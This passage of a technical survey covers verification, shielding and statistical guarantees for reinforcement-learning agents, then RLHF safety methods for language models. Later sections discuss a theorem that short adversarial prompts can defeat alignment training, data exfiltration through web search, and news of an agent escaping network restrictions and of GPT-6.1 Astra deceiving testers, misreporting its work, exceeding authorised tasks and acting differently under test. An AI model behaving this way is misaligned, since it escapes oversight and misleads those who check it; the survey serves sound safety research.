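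This evidence comes from two simple tasks, so the ranking of the filters may not hold for other systems. The safety result is better supported because its proof covers the worst disturbance within the bound, while the experiments only sampled disturbances at random.

### A logic for what players can achieve

Attractors answer one question, whether a player can force play into a given set of positions. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed, is a formal language for a wider range of questions about what players can achieve. Its central expression is

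⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ψ means that the players in group A have a joint strategy that makes ψ true in every possible run, whatever the other players do. The letter G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". The claim that the defender has a strategy that always keeps the game safe is therefore written ⟨⟨Defender⟩⟩ G safe, and the claim that a winning attack exists is written ⟨⟨Attacker⟩⟩ F unsafe. In the small game, the defender's formula is true and the attacker's is false. Removing the move from d1 to a1 reverses both results.

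*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a program that checks such formulas in a more expressive version of the logic. The program converts the condition ψ into a small machine that tracks whether a run satisfies it, combines the machine with the model, and solves the resulting game. For runs of limited length, this is a safety game, which the program solves by starting with all the acceptable states and repeatedly removing those from which the group can't guarantee staying in the remaining set.

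To handle large models, the program represents sets of states with compact diagrams instead of listing every state. On a test problem with counters, a version that lists the states took more than 27 hours to handle nearly 500,000 states, while the version with diagrams handled over three million in less than an hour and a half.

The researchers also modelled an attack on five servers. The attacker scans servers for weaknesses, breaks in and gains administrator rights. Two defenders with a shared budget can monitor servers, remove intruders or reinstall a server, and each action has a cost. All three players move at the same time. The program checked whether the attacker can guarantee that it holds server 1 at the end. Each check took less than an hour, even for models with more than a million states.

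They then looked for the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee a good outcome after ten steps. The answer depended on the rule for how suspicious a defender must be before it may act. It was 10 under the most economical rule, 12 under another and 14 under the remaining two.

Unlike the five-host study, this result includes negative verdicts. With a budget of 9, no joint strategy of the defenders gives the guarantee under any of the four rules. Every defence in the model therefore fails against some attacker strategy, but because the players move simultaneously, there may be no single attacker strategy that beats every defence.

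The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The researchers say it ensures that no server remains compromised, but their formula mentions only server 1. The formula also has the form FG, "eventually always", which in a finite run means only that the server is clean at the end. An attacker could hold the server for several steps, copy its data and leave without violating the formula. Guaranteeing that the server is never compromised would need G ("always") alone, which might require a larger budget or be impossible.

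The model also only approximates the defenders' limited view. If players see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide every formula of this logic. The method therefore lets strategies depend on the full state and uses the suspicion rules to restrict which actions are available. A strategy may still choose among those actions using facts that a real defender wouldn't know, so a budget that is sufficient in the model could be too small in practice.

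Another approach is to have a language model generate a strategy and a program check it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) does this for strategies that consist of short lists of rules, in models with up to 50 states. The system gave the right outcome for 92% of the problems. A strategy that passes the check is proven to work, however the language model produced it. But if the language model finds no valid strategy, one may still exist. Ruling that out would require checking every list of rules up to the permitted length, and even that would not show whether a longer list could succeed.

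## How far do guarantees carry over to trained networks and real systems?

A positive result in a safety game doesn't prove that a particular trained network is safe. A shield can make up for this but has to run at every step. The alternative is to check the network itself before using it.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 250 agents to reach a target in a small two-dimensional world with obstacles. The five best each had a success rate between 91% and 97% and no collisions in 100 random trials. Yet a verifier, a program that covers every possible input, found situations in which each of the five would hit a wall. The researchers analysed hundreds of agents this way, and none was safe on every input.

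In a separate measurement, the five agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. These rates are consistent with their collision-free records, because 100 trials without a collision only show that the rate is probably below 3%.

### Bounding what a network can output

To verify a network N, a developer writes a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q that describes the unwanted output. The verifier decides whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). For example, P might be "there is a wall just to the left" and Q "the robot turns left". If no such x exists, the network never makes this mistake, even though P may cover infinitely many inputs. If one does exist, the verifier returns it.

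The fastest methods bound the network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum, and any output above 1.5 is unsafe. These methods calculate that each hidden unit is between 0 and 1, so the output must be between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove safety, because it ignores that the two units are never both positive.

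Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0, so the output is at most 1. The same holds for x between −1 and 0 with the units swapped. The two halves cover every input, so the network is safe.

Many networks use ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x), so each one either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once we know which ones output zero, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

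Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so any method that always gives the right answer will probably take exponentially long on some networks. Their solver tries to limit the running time by letting the input and output of a ReLU disagree temporarily and repairing the disagreements one by one. It considers the ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only if it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems don't require such splits. The Reluplex solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, including those of a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions.

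*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) distinguishes verifiers from falsifiers. Both report only real counterexamples. A verifier finds one for every unsafe policy, so if it finds none, the policy is safe in the model. A falsifier may miss some unsafe policies. A trained attacker is at best a falsifier, so its failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

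A developer can also repair a policy by repeatedly searching for counterexamples and retraining the policy to remove them. If a verifier does the searching and this loop ends, the policy is safe, but the loop may never end. The nine rounds of Go training had the same structure, with a trained attacker in place of the verifier. Boetius and Leue propose speeding up the repair with a second network that predicts whether a state will lead to harm. Their method also corrects this second network whenever it misses a known counterexample, but they have not yet tested the method.

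### Many steps and a memory

Checking one decision at a time has two weaknesses. The verifier may report an input that never occurs in actual play, and an action that looks harmless now may make harm unavoidable later. Reachability analysis addresses both problems by following the policy and its environment together. It starts with all possible initial states and computes every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on.

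Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti verify agents with a memory in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025). A network defender may need a memory because a single set of alarms rarely shows the whole situation. Their program first passes ranges of values through the neural network and the environment, which is fast, but the ranges become too wide after a few steps. It then switches to an exact method that uses a 0-or-1 variable for each either-or choice, such as whether a ReLU is on.

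In one test, a policy with two memory layers of 32 units each controlled a simulated moon lander. The program had to determine whether the lander's tilt would stay below 6° after a given number of steps, whatever the wind did.

| Steps ahead | Copying the network once per step (older method) | Exact method alone | Ranges first, then the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
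| 3 | 414 seconds | 26 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 8,649 seconds | 78 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 | over 10,000 seconds | 1,392 seconds | 396 seconds |

The newest method is much faster, but the time still rises almost eightfold between five steps and ten. An episode of CAGE 4 lasts 500 steps, and if that growth continued, 20 steps would take about seven hours and 30 steps about two and a half weeks.

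Proving safety over unlimited time needs a different method. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system stays safe forever, but a program can sometimes find an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If all the states in the set are safe, the system stays safe forever. If the defender follows the shield, the winning region of a safety game is such a set.

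The tests used policies that balance a pole on a moving cart. For a policy with two memory layers of 16 units each, the program proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced forever. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the program exceeded its limit of 10,000 seconds on two of the four versions of the question. Both policies have 32 memory units, so the difficulty depends on more than the number of units.

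### Following the policy through its environment

A program can also check a policy without looking inside the network. If the environment has finitely many states, the program starts from the initial state, runs the policy to get an action, records every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which each possible next state has a fixed probability given the current one. A model checker can then calculate the probability of harm.

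*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this to several trained agents that take turns. In a simple betting game, a model of everything 23 agents could do had 100,663,296 states, and the computer ran out of memory with 24 agents. With the trained policies fixed, the model for 100 agents had only 100 states, and checking it took about five minutes. In another game, the program took 47 seconds to calculate a 36% probability that three agents collecting coins would collide.

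The agents' networks have up to four layers of 256 units, making them far larger than those Hosseini and colleagues tested. Gross's program can handle networks this large because it only has to run them. The environment can still be too large. The program could check the end of a simulated Pokémon battle, but it didn't finish checking a full battle within 24 hours.

Fixing the policies of all the agents, including any opponents, reduces the number of states and gives an exact version of the test claim. For the policy claim, the program would have to follow every move the attacker could make, so the number of states would grow again.

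Gross's method also replaces a stochastic policy with one that always takes the most probable action. This change nearly tripled the losses of KEEP, the CAGE 4 defender. A verdict on the simplified policy may therefore be wrong for the policy in use.

### What a verdict depends on

All these methods prove something about a model, and the model may leave out a move that is possible in reality. In the five-position game, the shield keeps play at a1, d1 and d2. Suppose the real network has a connection, missing from the model, that lets the attacker go straight from a1 to U. The attacker then wins on its first move, even though the defender follows the shield. Kushwaha and Biron mention sensor noise, outside disturbances and unmodelled dynamics as reasons the guarantees in their review can fail on real machines.

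The safety rule is part of the model too. In the five-host study, an intruder could copy every record in the database without breaking the rule, as long as the backup is intact.

A real attacker may do something that the threat model excludes. In the five-host study, removing the limit on Destroy actions didn't change the verdict, but it greatly reduced the share of moves that the shield permits. Under the limit, an intruder that has used two Destroy actions can't use another, so the shield may let the defender continue with only three hosts running, one of them controlled by the intruder. A third Destroy action would then break the safety rule.

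Many models also assume that the defender sees the full state. Suppose an alarm shows that the intruder has taken either the web server or the workstation, and the defender must isolate the right one immediately. A defender that sees the full state always has a safe move, so the verdict is positive, but a defender that sees only the alarm has to guess. Limited observation is easier to handle when checking a finished policy, because the program can track the full state while giving the policy only its own observations, as Hosseini and colleagues do.

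Assumptions about turn-taking can be just as misleading. In the five-host model, restoring or repairing a host takes one turn. If it took five steps, as a restore does in CAGE 4, the intruder would have won the play described in the previous section. A more cautious defence might still be safe, but checking that would require solving a new game.

Finally, the network in use may not compute exactly what the verifier assumed, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit of the sum. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two machines that add the same terms in a different order can get different outputs and, when two actions have nearly equal scores, choose different actions.

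Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for the cases where they matter. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs on which a classifier contradicted the claims of a complete verifier, which should always reach the right answer. They also constructed networks that made a less exact verifier give wrong results, which a dishonest supplier could presumably do too. They conclude that a verifier must either model the rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause.

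### How quickly the models grow

Adding detail to a model makes the verdict more relevant but harder to compute. In the five-host study, each host multiplies the number of positions by five, and everything else contributes a factor of 48. The next table keeps the factor of 48 and varies only the number of hosts.

| Hosts | Positions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 468,750,000 |
| 13 (the number in CAGE 2) | 58,593,750,000 |
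| 20 | about 4.6 quadrillion |

The number of moves grows even faster, because each host also adds actions. If doubling the hosts doubles the number of actions, the program has to examine three million moves for five hosts and about 19 billion for ten.

Robots have the same problem with continuous states. Kushwaha and Biron report that checking safety on a grid of points works for up to about six to eight state variables. With 100 points per variable, eight variables give 10¹⁶ points. Filters can handle 20 to 30 variables if an engineer designs a suitable barrier function, a formula that measures how close the system is to the edge of its safe region. Neural networks have learned such functions for 50 to 100 variables, but verifying them by repeatedly searching for counterexamples rarely works for more than 12, so a larger learned function may contain undetected errors.

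A safety model can leave out details that don't affect safety. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) trained an agent to play Pacman, where the player collects coins in a maze while avoiding a ghost. Each coin is either there or gone, so every additional coin doubles the number of states. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out of the safety model, which reduced it to a manageable size of just over 100,000 states. For a computer network, a designer might similarly model which machines lead to the database and ignore the contents of their disks. The guarantee carries over only if the simpler model still allows every attack that is possible in the full system.

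### Guarantees that leave something to chance

Sometimes no policy is completely safe. A robot on an icy bridge may slip whatever it does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore build a shield that keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a limit p.

The program first computes the lowest achievable risk from each state. The usual calculation approaches this risk from below, so stopping early would make a state look safer than it is. The program therefore uses a version that also gives an upper bound. The agent starts with a risk allowance of p and uses it to set an allowance for each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of each next state, can't exceed the current allowance, and no state may receive less than its upper bound.

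Suppose the allowance is 5%, and an action leads to a completely safe state with probability 0.9 and to a state with a minimum risk of 20% with probability 0.1. The action needs an allowance of at least 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so the shield permits it. The agent can save the other 3% for later, for instance by giving the safe state an allowance of 2% and the risky one 32%. If the probability of reaching the risky state were 0.3, the action would need 6%, and the agent could choose it only as part of a random mixture with safer actions.

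The researchers prove that every policy that learns inside this shield respects the limit, from the first training episode on. In Pacman, they set the limit at 1%, so over 500 episodes the ghost should catch the agent at most about five times on average, however badly the agent plays. An earlier type of probabilistic shield, by Jansen and colleagues, has no such guarantee and can exceed its limit in practice.

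In every test environment, agents with the new shield also earned more reward than agents trained with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier, probably because those methods learn slowly under strict limits. But the 1% limit depends on knowing how the ghost moves, so it no longer applies if the agent faces a cleverer ghost. One could instead compute the risk against the worst possible ghost, which would turn the calculation back into a two-player game.

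Smoothing certificates do cover an attacker, but only one that falsifies the agent's readings. Wu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues developed such methods for reinforcement learning in 2021. In the version by Kumar and colleagues, the defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy sees it. The attacker may also change the readings, in a way that depends on what has happened so far. Its budget B limits the square root of the sum of all its squared changes during an episode. If the agent succeeds with probability p without an attack, its probability of success under any attack within the budget is at least

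Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 299 noisy test episodes out of 299. With 95% confidence, p is then at least 99%. If B equals σ, the formula gives a success rate of at least 90.8% against every attacker within the budget. Random tests thus support a claim about all attackers in a threat model, which is normally impossible. This works because the noise makes small changes hard to distinguish from chance. The defender adds the imprecision here, unlike in the section on test attackers, where the attackers were imprecise by nature.

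However, the noise has to be large. In an episode of 200 steps with a change of size 0.05 at every step, B is about 0.71. Setting σ equal to B makes the noise 14 times as large as each change, and few policies can work well with readings that noisy. Halving the noise lowers the guaranteed success rate to about 63%. The certificate also doesn't apply to an intruder who makes ordinary moves in a network instead of slightly changing the readings.

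Statistical model checking scales best of all. It runs the model many times with random outcomes and counts how often something goes wrong. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of how many states the model has. But the attacker in each run must follow a fixed strategy, so the estimate supports only a test claim about that strategy.

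| Method | What is random | What the guarantee covers in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic shield | The environment, with known probabilities, and the policy's own choices | Every policy inside the shield |
| Smoothing certificate | The noise added by the defender, the environment and the test sample | Every way of changing the readings within the budget |
| Statistical model checking | Everything in the sampled runs | Nothing, because the attacker's strategy is fixed |

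### Scale or certainty

These limits are one argument for soft methods. Verifiers have proved properties of policies with a few dozen memory units over ten steps, while penalties and Lagrange multipliers work for much larger problems. Kushwaha and Biron also find that soft methods scale best. Soft methods can work without a model, and a proof about a bad model may create false confidence.

Critics answer that soft methods are weakest against rare catastrophes, where failure matters most. Corsi and colleagues call constrained training heuristic because it can't guarantee that a policy always behaves correctly. On common tasks such as balancing a pole or flying a small drone, Kushwaha and Biron report zero or near-zero violation rates for agents with a hard filter and rates of 1% to 10% for those with reward shaping. They caution that the studies differ too much to compare directly.

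Both arguments seem right. The lack of a good model is a strong reason to train an agent with soft methods, and many systems may have no alternative. But it doesn't make a winning attack less likely to exist, so it can't justify the policy claim.

### Soft training with a hard filter

Developers can combine soft and hard methods. Kushwaha and Biron recommend shaping the reward during training and using a hard filter whenever the agent acts. On pendulum and car-following tasks, agents with a filter needed 30% to 60% fewer training samples than agents without one to reach the required level of safety, because they didn't spend time on unsafe episodes.

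Action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, can make learning harder. If the highest safe speed is 10 and the agent chooses 12, projection reduces it to 10. If the agent chooses 30, it also gets 10 and the same reward, so it can't learn from the reward that 12 was closer to safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

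They compare two ways to include the filter in training. It can be part of the environment, so that the agent learns from experience what happens to its actions, or it can be the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how each change to the network affects the filtered action. In the speed example, changing the request from 30 to 29 has no effect on the filtered action, so the second approach gives the algorithm no signal for changing the network. The experiments confirm that aliasing does more harm with the second approach.

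The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the filter limits speed to 10 and the penalty is 1 point per unit of correction, the agent loses 2 points for requesting 12 and 20 points for requesting 30, so it learns to request less. Markgraf and colleagues add a similar penalty to the second approach, which can then match or beat the first. The penalty may also help if the filter fails, since an agent that rarely needs correction is probably safer without the filter.

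When no available action satisfies every condition, a safety filter may relax one of them and subtract a penalty for the violation. According to Kushwaha and Biron, a filter that relaxes its safety condition this way is hard only when a safe action exists, and soft otherwise. An attacker would then try to steer the system into a state where the filter relaxes that condition.

Filters can also be slow. In a two-dimensional environment used by Corsi and colleagues, a shield that checked every action against 1,000 logical rules made episodes take 31 to 40 times as long, although it changed only about 5% to 11% of the actions. The researchers therefore used a verifier to find where the policy needs no shield.

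The method first divides the inputs into regions and tests random points in each. If it finds no unsafe point in a region, a verifier checks the whole region. About 60,000 regions fail one of these two tests, so the program merges them into fewer, larger ones. These larger regions may include some safe inputs, but they include every unsafe one. The shield runs only when the agent is in one of them.

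The preparation took about two hours per policy, mostly for verification. Afterwards, the shield ran on 29% to 45% of the steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as they did without a shield. This is a big improvement, but it is still slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

On a second task, robot navigation through an unknown space, the overhead was much smaller, between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But the researchers skipped the verifier on this task to save time and relied only on the randomly sampled points. If the sampling missed an unsafe spot, the shield would be switched off there.

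## Does the argument hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers make chatbots helpful and polite largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The attacker is anyone who can choose text that the model reads, usually a user.

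*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, which is 88% for a difference of 2 and 99.995% for a difference of 10. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores.

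### A probability that never reaches zero

A model that pursues only the score tends to write worse responses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model before this training. For a prompt x, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that the model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and positive otherwise. The weight β now applies to this divergence instead of to harm.

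The best policy has a simple formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when π = π\*.

An exponential is never zero, so π\* gives some probability to every response the reference model could write. The same is true of the softmax policies in the section on penalties. A low score makes a harmful response rarer but leaves it possible, so this training is soft.

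Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response to some prompt with probability 0.001, that response scores −10, all other responses score 0, and β is 1. Then Z is very close to 1, and the trained model gives the harmful response with probability 0.001 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 in 100 million. If 10 million people send that prompt, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them gets the harmful response.

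That risk is small, and a smaller β would make it negligible. With β = 0.1, the factor is e⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody would ever see the response. So "never exactly zero" is a weak objection by itself. The bigger problem is that the calculation holds for only one prompt. The attacker chooses the prompt, and both the reference probability and the score difference depend on it.

| Harmful response under the reference model | How much lower it scores | Harmful response after training (β = 1) |
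|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0000045% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 99.3% |

In the first three rows, the reward model penalises the harm equally, but the prompt makes the reference model more likely to produce it. In the last two, the reward model also penalises the harm too little, perhaps because nobody compared responses to prompts like these.

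### Two scores and a price

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately, rather than making a single score balance them. Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second ranking and the labels, so that harmful responses should have a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero.

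The researchers first write down the constraint they would like, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt in the training distribution. They then explain that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, and replace it with an average:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here d is a margin that the developer sets. As in the constrained problems for robots, a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the constraint. The training also penalises distance from the reference model, so for any fixed λ the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r − λC)/β). A larger λ makes harmful responses rarer, but again not impossible.

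The constraint on average cost is weaker here than in the robot tests because costs can be negative. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of +18, the average is zero and the model meets the constraint with d = 0. For a robot whose cost counts unsafe steps, an average of zero would mean no unsafe steps.

Dai and colleagues still got good results when they trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. None of the seven fixed penalty weights the researchers tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the moving multiplier did.

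At a rate of 2.45%, someone who sends 100 such prompts still has about a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful response, if the outcomes are independent. The evaluation included some prompts from a red team, which attacked the model before the second and third rounds of training. No red team attacked the final model in this way, so the 2.45% doesn't show how the model would do against attackers who had studied it. The experiments covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

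Researchers have since changed almost every part of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors and presents its own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Among the successors it lists, SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning loop. RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average, much like the stochastic-dominance limits in the section on constrained optimisation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original multiplier method to models that also take images as input.

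### Confidence in an average

Chittepu and colleagues add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, then measures the cost of its responses to the prompts it set aside. From m such costs it computes an upper bound on the true average,

average + t · (standard deviation)/√m

where t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is at most zero, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. The theorem says that the method returns a model with a true average cost above the limit with probability at most δ, provided that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples.

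With δ = 0.1, the theorem gives 90% confidence, over the random draw of the sample, in a statement about the average cost. It does not imply that 90% of responses are safe, or that each response is safe with 90% probability. Suppose 4,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the average is then about −0.3, so the model passes. But if the costs follow a bell curve, 48% of the responses have a cost above zero.

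The real models did far better than this invented one. The cost model classified 97% to 99% of their responses as safe. In GPT-4's comparisons of harmlessness on 100 new prompts, HC-RLHF won 46, Safe RLHF won 29, and 25 were ties. In 30 repetitions with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. If the repetitions were independent, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

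The confidence applies only to the distribution of prompts that supplied the training and test data. Chittepu and colleagues assume that this distribution stays the same after release and write that adversarial adaptation can weaken the guarantee. For example, users may rephrase their requests or send kinds of harmful prompts that were rare in training. An attacker who sends only the worst prompt replaces the distribution altogether, as in the twenty-choice example.

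Another weakness is that the guarantee covers only the cost model's numbers, so it is only as good as that model. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to place the boundary between harmful and harmless at zero. Chittepu and colleagues dropped that step and trained their cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost leaves all comparisons unchanged, so this training does not force zero to be the boundary. A developer would have to check the cost model against human labels before relying on the guarantee.

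### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt exists that defeats the training, however rare the bad behaviour was beforehand. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat the model as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. Safety training makes α small, but α is only the weight on P₋ before any prompt. The model continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt can shift the weight from one component to the other.

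The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is above zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components remain distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already written, its next sentence differs from what P₊ would write by more than a fixed amount k, measured by the KL divergence. (The paper calls this amount β.)

Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is about

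(1/k) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

For two behaviours in the LLaMA family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and k at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives an attack length of between two and seven sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, making α a million times smaller adds only 13.8/k, or at most three more sentences. Training that seems to have almost eliminated a behaviour may therefore have made the attack only slightly longer.

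A fixed instruction at the start of every conversation also makes the guaranteed prompt longer, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own well-behaved replies hinder the attacker too. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that this comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. Yet best-of-n sampling adds only log(n)/k to the length of the guaranteed prompt, or at most a sentence and a half for n = 1,000.

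How far this applies to real models depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture of two parts, but P₋ also has to stay bad after every prompt. A model that always recovered after a few bad sentences might have no such part. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components from a real model, so as a stand-in for P₋ they used a version of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. The ordinary chat model turned towards the bad behaviour after about three sentences, which is roughly what the theory predicts. This is reasonable support for the mechanism, but the behaviours tested were "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", which are traits and opinions rather than dangerous acts.

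The experiments also suggested that RLHF may partly help an attacker. The estimate of k was only a fifth as large for the model before RLHF, and a larger k shortens the prompt an attack needs. The researchers conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour.

The theorem doesn't rule out every defense. It doesn't apply to prompts shorter than its bound, so a strict limit on prompt length might help, though an attack could exist below the bound too. It also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the model's output. Finally, it doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, but the formula for π\* suggests that training with a KL penalty won't make α zero.

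### Why nobody can write down the game

The theorem shows that a whole class of trained models has winning prompts, but not that every possible defence loses. A model that never answers can't write anything harmful, so a safe defence exists if the only aim is to avoid harmful text. Dai and colleagues similarly say that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful. Whether a safe defence exists is therefore only an interesting question if the defence must also be useful.

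In a safety game for language, the positions would be texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts that are 1,000 pieces long, far more than there are positions in Go. Size alone might not prevent model checking, because some model checkers use compact diagrams to represent large sets of positions.

The unsafe set is the harder problem, because nobody has a rule that decides for every text whether it is harmful. The same chemistry answer can help a teacher or a poisoner, and a harmless answer can become harmful when combined with one from another conversation. In the Safe RLHF study, crowdworkers agreed with one another on harmlessness only 66.5% of the time.

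A cost model could serve as the rule. In the same study, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. A verdict based on it would prove only how the cost model rates a text, so an attacker would look for harmful texts that it rates as harmless.

### What a filter on tools can guarantee

Safety is easier to check when a language model acts through tools, such as programs that read files or send messages. A model can phrase a request in endless ways, but the software that carries it out accepts only a few kinds of call. Some rules about these calls are precise enough to check.

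Suppose an office assistant can read private files and send messages outside the company. Once it has read a private file, it may send a message outside only if the owner has approved that message. A safety model needs only three states for this rule: no private file read, private file read, and rule broken. The filter tracks the current state and blocks unapproved outside messages after a private file has been read.

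To prove that this works, we can treat the language model as an attacker that may request any call at any time. No sequence of requests leads to the third state, because the filter blocks the only move into it. The proof covers every prompt, including one that has taken over the model completely, because the filter never reads the prompt. A designer could use the same method to enforce other rules about the order or number of calls, such as "delete at most two files" or "spend at most $100".

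Such a filter can't detect whether an approved message is a lie or whether a program the assistant wrote does what it should. The proof also holds only if every way of getting information out of the company counts as sending a message. If the assistant can search the web, it could put the contents of the private file into a search query.

Designers can miss a route in practice. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have been offline during training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In a formal model of that network, the gap would have been a missing move, like the unmodelled link from a1 to U in the five-position game.

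### A failed test and a passed one

Developers still base release decisions mainly on tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, which Mint explains as one between persistence on hard tasks and the risk of unauthorised actions.

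A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. The UK AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks. A tester who had looked only at other behaviour would have missed this tendency.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may then not be enough to distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one. The argument assumes that two models can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, as the two agents in the toy game did when training never took them to d1.

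OpenAI hopes to put the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This may well fix the problems the tests found, but the retrained model may still have others, as in the Go experiments.

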